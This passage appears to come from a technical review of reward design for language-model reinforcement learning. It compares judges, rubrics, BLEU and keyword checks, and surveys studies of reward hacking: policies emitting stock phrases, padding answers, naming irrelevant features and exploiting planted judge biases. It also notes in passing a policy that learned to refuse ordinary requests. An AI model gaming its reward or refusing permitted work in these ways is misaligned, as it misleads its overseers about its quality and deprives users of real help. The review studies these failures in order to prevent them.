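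A good answer can also say more than the reference. A reply to the question about the sky might add that violet light scatters even more than blue but that our eyes are less sensitive to it, which is true and answers an obvious follow-up question. A judge following RefEval's instruction to discourage anything beyond the reference would count this addition as a fault, while a judge without that instruction would have to rely on its own knowledge to check it. Using several references reduces the problem only a little. Letting the 11 judges vote with references from five different models raised their accuracy from 81.4% to 82.3%.

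A judge given a reference answer may still fail to compare it properly with the response. Published tests show that such judges can give credit to responses with no content, and that retraining them on these responses, labeled as wrong, greatly reduces the false positives.

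## Which scoring errors a policy learns to exploit

Some language-model judges approve a response containing only a colon. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of scoring errors and concludes that the frequency of an error matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger it. One of those studies trained a policy with a judge that gave credit for stock openings, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Another reversed the scores on 40% of its mathematics questions, yet the policy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% under accurate scores.

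The most detailed evidence on open-ended text comes from rubric rewards. Policies trained on them earned more and more credit for criteria they had not met.

### One wrong score among eight

Suppose a scorer gives only 0 or 1 and credits $k$ of the $G$ responses in a group. The GRPO advantages are then

$$\hat A_{\text{credited}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad \hat A_{\text{uncredited}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

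The rarer a score is within its group, the stronger its effect, so a single error among eight responses can do a lot or nothing at all:

| Group | Advantage of the misjudged response | Advantage of each other response |
|---|---|---|
| A bad response scored 1, seven bad ones scored 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| A good response scored 0, seven bad ones scored 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A good response scored 0, seven good ones scored 1 | −2.65 | +0.38 |

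The false positive in the top row gets the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. With the false negative in the middle row, the policy doesn't change and a chance to learn is lost. In the bottom row, a false negative does harm because the update pushes the policy away from a good response. This happens more often as the policy improves, because most responses then earn credit.

Training also makes false positives more common, because the policy repeats the behavior that was wrongly rewarded and the same error turns up in more groups. False negatives become rarer as the policy produces fewer of the responses that are wrongly rejected. The policy loses some variety, for instance by always writing "3 hours" and never "180 minutes", but its answers stay correct.

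*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bases a training method on a related asymmetry. When a language model checked its own answers, nearly all the answers it rejected were wrong, but a substantial share of those it accepted were wrong too. The method therefore relies only on the rejections.

### Random errors and errors with a trigger

Let $\rho^+$ be the probability that a bad response gets credit and $\rho^-$ the probability that a good one doesn't. If the errors are random, the expected difference in score between a good and a bad response shrinks from 1 to

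$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

Random errors therefore slow learning, as random mislabeling did in the earlier DPO example. At $J=0$ the policy learns nothing, and below zero it learns in the wrong direction. The formula weights false positives and false negatives equally, but false positives did slightly more harm in a code-generation experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite. With $J = 0.3$, the policy scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

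Unlike random errors, errors tied to a recognizable feature give the policy something to imitate. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted such errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, rewarding the word "python" reduced the policy's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, and rewarding answers that opened with "Certainly" held it at 64.3%. When the trigger earned credit only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

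The error rate at the start of training poorly predicted how much the errors harmed the policy. In one comparison, one checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one, while another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first but led to worse policies, probably because it steadily pushed their answers in one direction, either too high or too low.

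### Rubrics made from reference answers

A rubric reward resembles the keyword checks of RLVRR, except that a judge decides whether the response meets each criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had GPT-4o or o3-mini read the reference answer to each prompt and write 7 to 20 criteria. Each criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$, which is 1.0 for an essential point, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. With $c_j(y)=1$ if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

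$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In another version, the judge reads the whole list and gives a single grade from 1 to 10.

The sky example shows how much depends on the judge. Response A is the correct paraphrase but omits the closing clause, and Response B claims that air molecules do *not* scatter blue light more than red.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B, careful judge | B, careless judge |
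|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that air molecules scatter blue light more than red | 1.0 | met | not met | met |
| Links scattering to the color of the sky | 0.7 | not met | met | met |
| Avoids false statements | 0.9 | met | not met | met |
| Reward | | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1 |

Gunjal and colleagues compared several rewards by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They tested it on 1,000 others:

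| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's grade, no reference answer | 23.9 |
| Judge's grade, with the reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written from the reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |

Reference answers clearly helped, whether the judge or the rubric writer read them. Gunjal and colleagues say that even the weakest rubric reward "significantly surpasses" a judge with the reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which favors policies that have learned to cover a list of points. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and graded the trained policies, which could have hidden any exploitation of its errors.

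### Credit for criteria the policy has not met

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, including Gunjal, later addressed this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained policies with one judge and checked them with a panel of three judges not used in training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

The rubrics came from *RubricHub* (2026), a collection of about 110,000 prompts in which medical and writing prompts have more than 30 criteria each on average. Mahmoud and colleagues say the rubrics were generated from reference responses. The judge saw only the prompt, the policy's response and the criteria, so a fact from a reference could affect the score only if it was written into a criterion.

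The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. They used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Before training, they compared each judge's verdicts on single criteria with the panel's majority vote:

| Judge | False positives, medicine | False negatives, medicine | False positives, science | False negatives, science |
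|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

When the weak judge was used for training, all three panel judges rejected a growing share of the criteria it had newly begun to credit. Measured by weight every 25 steps, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The share also rose by about 25 points in medical runs that used the weak judge to train policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem is not confined to small policies.

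Part of this rise may come from the measure itself. As real improvements run out, errors make up a larger share of new credit, even if the policy produces no more of them than before. But the panel's scores stopped improving while the weak judge's scores kept rising, which is the usual sign of reward hacking.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 53,000 criteria that a judge had wrongly marked as met by the cause of the error. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of the criterion, for example by listing two symptoms instead of three. In 35%, the judge credited something the response had only implied or left out, such as the reason for a recommendation. In the other 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mere mention of the topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three causes were nearly the same for both judges and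 hardly changed during training.

The decline also appeared on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria and was graded by a different model, GPT-4.1. The score of the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, still well above its starting point. Mahmoud and colleagues write that the policy lost 25% of its gain, but the loss works out to about 19% from the scores they list. With the strong judge, the score peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

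The weak judge's score did not show that training should stop at step 200, but a measure based on the policy's own probabilities did. The researchers showed the policy the rubric, had it write responses, and compared how probable those responses were with and without the rubric. The two probabilities converge as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing it. In every run, they were closest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Under the weak judge, they then stopped converging or moved apart.

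### Quality that the rubric leaves out

A policy can also gain reward while the judge applies every criterion correctly. On the medical prompts, with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it graded by the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4%. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

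| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues point to the rubrics, in which 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something and only 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted content. A rubric writer can easily list facts that an answer should contain, but will struggle to foresee everything false or irrelevant it might add. In the sky example, a rubric without the criterion on false statements would give full marks to a correct explanation followed by three invented ones.

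This evidence is weaker than the evidence on judge errors. When grading without the rubric, the panel had instructions to look for false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several mistakes, which may explain some of its preference for the untrained policy. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The researchers did not test whether adding more criteria that penalize errors would prevent the decline, and they did not ask people which answers they preferred.

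### Biases planted in a judge

An ordinary judge has many biases, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has learned to exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added one known bias to the reward at a time. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, received an ordinary rubric score, plus a 0.5-point bonus if its response had a certain feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They measured quality by the rubric score without the bonus.

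The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings. On the instruction-following prompts, exploitation began around step 116 for particular words, step 301 for a special format and step 478 for self-praise. Across the six settings, it began earlier when the rewarded feature had accompanied good responses more often in the first 60 steps. In those cases, ordinary learning makes the feature more common before the bonus has much effect. In the other two settings, the policy never adopted the feature. Wang and colleagues suspect the feature was too rare in those kinds of answers for the policy to find it in time.

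Training with the bonus for self-praise could do large harm. On medical prompts, training with the ordinary rubric score raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1. A benchmark judge can miss such harm. After training on the instruction-following prompts, the policy scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following with the bonus and 33.3 without it, but its Arena-Hard score was two points higher with the bonus.

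### An exact checker beside the faulty ones

In the rubric experiments, the measure of true quality was itself a language model. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this by choosing a task in which a program can compute the true score of every response. The policy explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. The rules depend on ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain, giving 124,416 possible situations, so a program can list every smallest set of features that is enough to settle the decision. The true score rises when the policy names these features and falls when it names others.

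The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps with this exact checker and with several faulty ones. They also scored every response with the exact checker to track the policy's true score, which was 0.731 before training.

| Checker that supplied the reward | True score after training (two figures mean two runs) |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| One access rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
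| Language model picks out the named features | 0.865 |
| Checks only the decision (allowed or blocked) | 0.714 |
| Ignores wrongly named features | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the named features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.678, 0.648 |

The checker that tested only whether the named features determined the decision was easy to exploit, because naming extra features never lowers the score. In one run, the checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The policy had begun to name features that played no role, much as Jiang and colleagues' policy padded its answers with keywords. With the checker that scored only the decision, the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps, because it already got nearly every decision right and the scores were tied.

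Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues also measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations. At the same rate of such mistakes, after correcting for steps with tied scores, checkers that gave too much credit did 2.3 times as much damage as those that gave too little. The checker that misread features at random tended to score too low, but it still did about as much damage in total as the most easily exploited one because its errors affected every step.

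In ten repeat runs with different software and models, the checker that tested only whether the named features settled the decision did damage every time, significantly in seven. But the damage was smaller, between 0.02 and 0.10 points compared with 0.22 in the original runs, and none of the explanations tested accounted for the difference.

### What the training record can't reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyzed mathematically how accepted errors spread. They assume a checker without false negatives. If it accepts a share $p$ of all responses and a share $q$ of the accepted ones are wrong, then the share of correct responses is $p(1-q)$. Suppose $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while $q$ rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The average reward goes up, but the share of correct responses falls from 0.35 to 0.30. In general, correctness falls whenever

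$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots denote rates of change.

Two factors determine whether $q$ grows. The first is how common wrong answers already are among the accepted ones. They contribute to the update in proportion to their share, so training favors them more strongly as that share rises. The second is what the wrong answers have in common with the right ones. An update that favors correct responses over rejected ones may also favor accepted errors over correct responses, or it may favor correct responses over accepted errors and slow the errors' spread. In a small simulation, correctness improved when $q$ started at 0.1, rose and then fell at 0.3, and fell throughout at 0.5.

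The prompts, responses, scores and gradients recorded during training would be the same if all accepted responses were correct. Moya and colleagues conclude that no monitor can reliably detect accepted errors from this record alone, so a monitor needs outside information about correctness. Mahmoud and colleagues got this information from the panel, and Baldo and colleagues got it from the language model that looked for suspicious habits.

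Moya and colleagues use audits to find out whether accepted responses are correct. Their correction makes responses that an audit found wrong less probable, and it removes any part of that change that would alter how fast the acceptance rate grows. The probability taken from wrong responses then goes to correct ones.

Researchers tested the correction on a half-billion-parameter Qwen2 model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The checker checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After ordinary GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

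The problem was unusually easy to produce and to fix in this test. Before GRPO, the researchers had fine-tuned the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples copied the hint, and a program could perform the audits without error. Auditing an essay would take a person or a much stronger judge, and either could be wrong.

### A leaky test that did little harm

Scoring errors do not always lead to exploitation. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks. In one version of the training, a program earned the reward by passing the roughly three tests that come with each task. In the other, it had to pass a separate set of about 105. Each version ran five times, for 400 steps each.

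The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points. But on new tasks, the models trained with them passed the stricter tests only 0.20 points less often, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned the reward but failed the stricter tests, and found that about 48% were wrong. The rest failed because of flaws in the stricter tests or for other reasons that didn't make them clearly wrong.

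The share of wrongly rewarded programs was as high at the start as later, and the model had made the same mistakes before training. These mistakes seem to have been ordinary bugs, each specific to its task. A bug that passes the tests for one task is unlikely to be rewarded on the next, whereas naming extra features or mentioning a topic in passing raises the score on almost any prompt. A more general trick might emerge with a larger model or a longer run.

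### Likely errors of each kind of reward

The table lists the errors each reward is likely to make and whether a policy has exploited them. The directions of error are only tendencies. For example, Gupta and Joshi cite a scalar reward model for mathematics that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. "Inferred" means the weakness follows from the reward's formula but has not appeared in training. Its absence is weak evidence of safety because the runs were short. Under the weak rubric judge, the HealthBench decline began only after the policy had written about 400,000 responses, five times as many as in a full RLVRR run.

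| Reward | Likely false positives | Likely false negatives | Exploited in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Long, confident or heavily formatted answers | Correct answers in a plain or unusual style | Observed by Gao and colleagues and by Baldo and colleagues |
| Judge without a reference | Text that misleads the judge; claims it can't check | True statements the judge doesn't know | Observed by Liu and colleagues |
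| Judge with a rubric | Criteria met only in part or in topic; false additions that no criterion forbids | Good points missing from the rubric | Observed by Mahmoud and colleagues and, with planted biases, by Wang and colleagues |
| Judge with a reference answer | Stock openings and empty responses | Correct additions that go beyond the reference | Observed on questions with known answers, in studies that Gupta and Joshi review; untested in long runs on open-ended prompts |
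| Word overlap (BLEU) | False text in the reference's wording | Correct paraphrases; answers much shorter than the reference | Inferred |
| Keywords in order, plus style checks | False sentences with the right keywords | Facts in a different order; useful repetition | Inferred; padding observed only with plain keyword matching |
| Probability of the reference answer | A wrong answer after good reasoning | Reasoning that leads to a valid answer unlike the reference | Inferred |
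| Final-answer verifier | A right answer from faulty work; anything the check skips | Right answers in an unexpected form | Observed with a deliberately incomplete check, by Moya and colleagues |

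## Why the published comparisons disagree

Published experiments rank the same rewards differently. Chang and colleagues found that training policies with BLEU worked nearly as well as training them with a scalar reward model, but Jiang and colleagues found that BLEU did much worse than a scalar reward model. Jiang and colleagues also found that keyword checks worked better than the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, yet Yin and colleagues got large gains by training with that same model. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in prompts, training settings and benchmarks.

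### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

An experiment that compares a final-answer verifier on mathematics with a reward model on chat changes both the prompts and the reward. Yin and colleagues separated the two. Every run used PPO and 5,000 prompts, with no KL penalty, and the prompts came from three pools:

- competition mathematics
- questions from the web with known answers, mostly about science and engineering
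- open-ended chat requests from a public collection called UltraFeedback, of which only 4.4% concerned mathematics

A rule-based verifier checked the final answers in mathematics, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model checked the answers to the web questions. The third reward was the Skywork model's score for the whole response. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition.

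| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Verifier for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
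| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Using the reward model to train on chat improved mathematics scores almost as much as using the verifier to train on mathematics. An error analysis of MATH-500 found that the gains came from better reasoning. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20% with either method, while badly formatted answers were rare even before training. Training with the verifier led to slightly higher scores on AIME and one of two coding tests.

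On the open-ended benchmarks, the choice of prompts had a larger effect than the choice of reward. With mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. Keeping the reward model and switching to chat prompts added another 26.9 points. With web questions, replacing the verifier with the reward model added 12.7 points, probably because answers to those questions can differ in more ways than solutions to a competition problem.

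More prompts of the same kind did not make up for the verifier's weakness. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained with the same web verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

### How well the result holds up

Yin and colleagues repeated four of the runs on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. The run that trained on chat with the reward model scored 63.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 85.1 on Arena-Hard, compared with 35.6 and 69.0 for the run that trained on mathematics with the verifier. Their MATH-500 scores were again close, at 81.0 and 82.4.

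They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that could already follow instructions. Training with the verifiers barely changed its AlpacaEval 2 score, from 20.8 to about 23, while training on chat with the reward model raised it to 35.1. The Qwen base models therefore probably gained so much from verifiers partly because they were learning to answer a request at all.

The size of the reward model's lead depends heavily on the judge. With Qwen2-72B as the judge, the chat policy led the two verifier policies by 26 to 31 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 14 to 15 on Arena-Hard. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the leads shrank to 10 to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2 and about 8 on Arena-Hard, still well above Gemini's margin of error of about two points.

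Length and formatting explain little of the chat policy's lead. Arena-Hard's optional correction for both reduced the lead only from 15.2 points to 14.2. With the correction, the chat policy scored 77.0 and the mathematics policy with the verifier scored 62.8.

The AlpacaEval 2 score of 61.2 may be unusually high. Chat policies trained with two smaller Skywork reward models scored 54.0 and 53.5, although they did slightly better on Arena-Hard. Before the length correction, the chat policy and the half-mathematics policy trained with the reward model had nearly equal win rates, 68.8% and 68.1%. The correction gave the chat policy a 7.2-point lead, even though its answers were longer. Yin and colleagues did not repeat the chat run, so a score in the mid-50s may be more typical. That would still be far above the verifier policies' scores.

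### Mixing the two rewards

The two half-mathematics, half-chat runs differ only in whether a verifier or the reward model scored the mathematics. Yin and colleagues conclude that the verifier helps a little on competition problems, since MATH-500 rose from 78.6 with the reward model to 81.0 with the verifier, and AIME rose from 12.9 to 14.1. But when they repeated the reward-model run with identical settings, it scored 80.6 on MATH-500 and 14.4 on AIME. The verifier's apparent benefit is therefore about the same size as the difference between the two reward-model runs.

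The evidence that it lowers AlpacaEval 2 scores is more convincing: the run with it scored 46.5, while the two runs without it scored 52.5 and 54.0. Part of the drop may come from how the rewards were combined. Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale, and did not test other divisors. GRPO would have made this choice unnecessary, because it rescales the scores separately for each prompt.

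They also applied the rewards one after the other:

| First stage | Second stage | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, verifier | Chat, reward model | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Web questions, verifier | Chat, reward model | 80.0 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Chat, reward model | Mathematics, verifier | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Chat, reward model | Web questions, verifier | 79.6 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

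Starting with mathematics gave the best MATH-500 score of all the 4-billion-parameter runs. But the two-stage policies had twice as much training as the others, so their scores don't show that separate stages are better than mixing. A second stage with a verifier also did not erase the gains from reward-model training, since Arena-Hard scores stayed within a point of the chat policy's 79.4.

### Why this does not rule out reference answers

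Yin and colleagues conclude that gains on open-ended prompts "require a reward model", but their experiment supports a narrower claim, that checking final answers is not enough. Both verifiers scored only the final answer, so an excellent explanation and a nearly unreadable one earned the same reward if they ended in the same number. BLEU, keyword checks and judges with a reference answer all use much more of the reference.

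The chat prompts had no final answer to check, so Yin and colleagues used only the reward model on them. They could have tested a reference-based reward on the same prompts, because UltraFeedback includes four responses to each one. In *MatrixReward* (2026), a language model turned those responses into rubrics.

Jiang and colleagues partly fill this gap. Their keyword and style checks, which use references and no reward model, improved open-ended scores more with open-ended prompts than with mathematics prompts. Open-ended prompts therefore helped with a reference-based reward too.

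### When BLEU matches a reward model

Chang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both compared BLEU with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, and both trained the same Qwen2.5 base models with GRPO. Almost everything else differed:

| | Chang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The 5,000 with the lowest BLEU scores, out of 50,000 | 10,000 chosen at random after a quality filter |
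| Reference answers | Written by people and language models | Written by GPT-4o-mini |
| Training responses | 40,000, up to 512 tokens each | 80,000, up to 1,024 tokens each |
| Reward model | An older Skywork model | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 |

Their averages cover different benchmarks, but both papers used Arena-Hard with the same judge and the same baseline model. The scores of the developers' own chat versions agree to within a point, so the Arena-Hard results are comparable across the two papers:

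| Training | 3B, Chang and colleagues | 3B, Jiang and colleagues | 7B, Chang and colleagues | 7B, Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.0 | 6.5 | 16.2 | 8.9 |
| BLEU | 11.0 | 26.6 | 29.3 | 44.1 |
| Scalar reward model | 12.8 | 33.7 | 29.8 | 53.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 15.6 | 27.3 | 31.4 | 53.2 |
| Developers' own chat version | 18.9 | 19.3 | 37.9 | 37.1 |

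BLEU looked competitive in Chang and colleagues' experiment mostly because the reward model did poorly there. With Jiang and colleagues' settings, the 7-billion-parameter BLEU policy scored 14.8 points higher, but the reward-model policy scored 23.7 points higher. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the two papers' results were similar, with BLEU achieving 69% of the reward model's gain in one and 74% in the other.

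Better reference answers can't explain the reward model's improvement, because it doesn't use them. The newer reward model may have helped, but the older one can also produce good policies. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) used the older reward model to train the same 7-billion-parameter base model on 7,500 real user requests, which raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.5 to 48.4.

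A likelier cause is that Chang and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens during training. Arena-Hard has difficult technical questions that often need long answers, and a policy can't learn to write long answers from a reward model if training cuts them off. The policy trained with the reward model averaged 493 tokens on Arena-Hard, while the fine-tuned policy averaged 747. The longer training in the other experiment may also have helped.

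### Prompts that favor BLEU

The choice of training prompts helped BLEU in Chang and colleagues' experiment. When they trained the larger Qwen model on 1,000 prompts, the BLEU policy scored 30.9 on Arena-Hard with the hardest prompts and 22.5 with random ones. The reward-model policy scored 28.5 with the hardest prompts. They did not test it with random prompts, but if its score had stayed the same, BLEU would have been 6 points behind instead of 2.4 ahead. Jiang and colleagues used random prompts, and the gap in their experiment was 9.4 points.

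The reference answers may have made BLEU less effective in the later experiment. The additional references from GPT-4o-mini averaged 652 tokens, almost as long as the Gemini references that had produced almost no improvement for Chang and colleagues. A higher token limit allowed the policy to write answers as long as these references, but the words they shared still made up a small part of the text.

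The choice of benchmarks also contributed to the disagreement. In Jiang and colleagues' results for the larger Qwen model, nearly half of BLEU's deficit in the average score comes from AlpacaEval 2, where the BLEU policy scored 19.9 and the reward-model policy 32.8. Chang and colleagues used neither AlpacaEval 2 nor IFEval, which revealed a different problem with BLEU.

Jiang and colleagues started their Llama run from a finished chat model. Training with BLEU raised its score on Arena-Hard, which tests answers to hard questions, from 34.3 to 39.6, but lowered its score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows exact instructions, from 76.8 to 69.2. The earlier experiment used a Llama base model that had only been fine-tuned, so it had less instruction-following skill to lose, and none of its benchmarks would have shown the loss.

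BLEU can come close to a reward model on difficult prompts with moderately long references, especially if responses are short. It is a poor choice for improving a finished chat model.

### When a reward model loses to keyword checks

Skywork-Reward-V2 beat verifiers that check only final answers in Yin and colleagues' runs, but lost to Jiang and colleagues' checks on the content and style of the whole response. These results seem to conflict because the two experiments compared the reward model with different alternatives.

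The experiments also measured different skills. On the Qwen base models, most of the keyword checks' lead came from the constraint-following benchmarks, IFEval and FollowBench. Yin and colleagues used neither benchmark. They measured open-ended quality only with AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where the keyword checks had led by less than 2 points.

In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments, training with the reward model raised a 7-billion-parameter base model's AlpacaEval 2 score by almost 44 points but lowered its score on IFBench, another test of instruction following, from 17.3 to 16.0. Whether a developer would consider this training a success therefore depends on which benchmark they use.

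Which experiment trained longer depends on whether length is measured in passes over the prompts or in responses sampled. Yin and colleagues made 15 passes, sampling one response per prompt each time, for about 61,000 responses in total. Jiang and colleagues made one pass but sampled eight responses per prompt, for 80,000. Measured in responses, training was longer in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, where the reward model lost.

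The 15-pass run also used twice the learning rate and allowed responses of up to 3,072 tokens instead of 1,024. The longer limit probably mattered, because the finished chat policy's responses averaged 1,062 tokens on Arena-Hard. The policy's AlpacaEval 2 score was still rising when training ended, from 42.4 after 5 passes to 45.1 after 10 and 61.2 after 15.

Training on the same prompts many times did not seem to hurt. A policy trained on 3,000 prompts scored 46.4 after 30 rounds, about the same as the 5,000-prompt policy after 40 rounds. Yin and colleagues observe that policies with more prompts did better, but they also trained those policies for longer. These two scores suggest that training time explains much of the improvement.

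With other settings, the reward model might also have done better in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. Their reward-model policy, based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, scored 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2, while Bhaskar and colleagues got 48.4 from the same base model with an older reward model. Differences in judging are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the developers' chat version scored similarly in both papers (35.6 in one and 37.1 in the other). The policy trained with keyword checks scored 33.6, so a better-trained reward-model policy could well have overtaken it on this benchmark, though perhaps not on IFEval.

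### What a fair test would hold equal

A fair test would start from one policy and use the same prompts, optimizer, response length limit and number of responses for every reward. Researchers should tune the learning rate and KL penalty separately for each reward, with the same amount of computing time for each, because a setting that suits one reward may hold back another.

The runs should also have access to the same information. Keyword checks bring GPT-4o-mini's reference answers into training, but a reward model doesn't use them. Fine-tuning the policy on these answers before reinforcement learning would let both methods benefit from them. Shi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on references greatly improved the policies they then trained with a scalar reward model.

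Comparisons of reference-based rewards and reward models should continue training until quality starts to fall on a measure that isn't part of the reward. A shorter run can favor a reward that improves quality quickly but is easy to exploit, and it can hide the advantage of a slower one. None of the direct comparisons ran training that long.

Having the policy reason before it answers can also change the result. Bhaskar and colleagues used a reward model to train each policy with and without written reasoning. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model, reasoning raised the average score on three chat benchmarks from 23.5 to 29.0. Chang and colleagues used BLEU as the reward, and their average score fell from 45.3 to 38.6 when they required reasoning. Their policy had to fit both the reasoning and the answer into 1,024 tokens, so it is unclear whether BLEU or the lack of space caused the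 decline.

### Shared weaknesses of the evaluations

Even with better-matched training, the judges' scores could be unreliable. A policy that had learned to refuse ordinary requests scored almost 90% on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, so a high score from a language model doesn't prove that an answer is useful. Scores can also be implausibly high without obvious deception. Bhaskar and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy that beat GPT-4o on WildBench and, by 58.7 to 56.5, on AlpacaEval 2. On the newer version of Arena-Hard, which they describe as having many mathematics and coding questions, the policy scored 22.9 and GPT-4o scored 32.1.

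The risk is greater when one model both supplies the reward and grades the result. In *MatrixReward*, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was the judge during training and on all four benchmarks, so a policy that learned to exploit its errors would get better scores on every test in the paper. Using a different judge for evaluation is an easy precaution. Rescoring a few policies with a third judge, as Yin and colleagues did, shows how much of a lead depends on the choice of judge.

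Using references and judges from the same developer may also bias a comparison toward reference-based rewards. Jiang and colleagues used OpenAI models to write the references, extract the checks and judge the answers. The baseline answers on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard came from OpenAI models too.

Chang and colleagues used an OpenAI judge with references from several developers, so their results give some idea of how large this effect is. Policies trained with BLEU did about equally well with references from OpenAI's o4-mini and from Anthropic's Claude. If the judge strongly preferred OpenAI's style, there should have been a clear gap. But the references also differed in length and quality, which could have masked such a preference, and BLEU may pass on less of a reference's style than Jiang and colleagues' style checks do.

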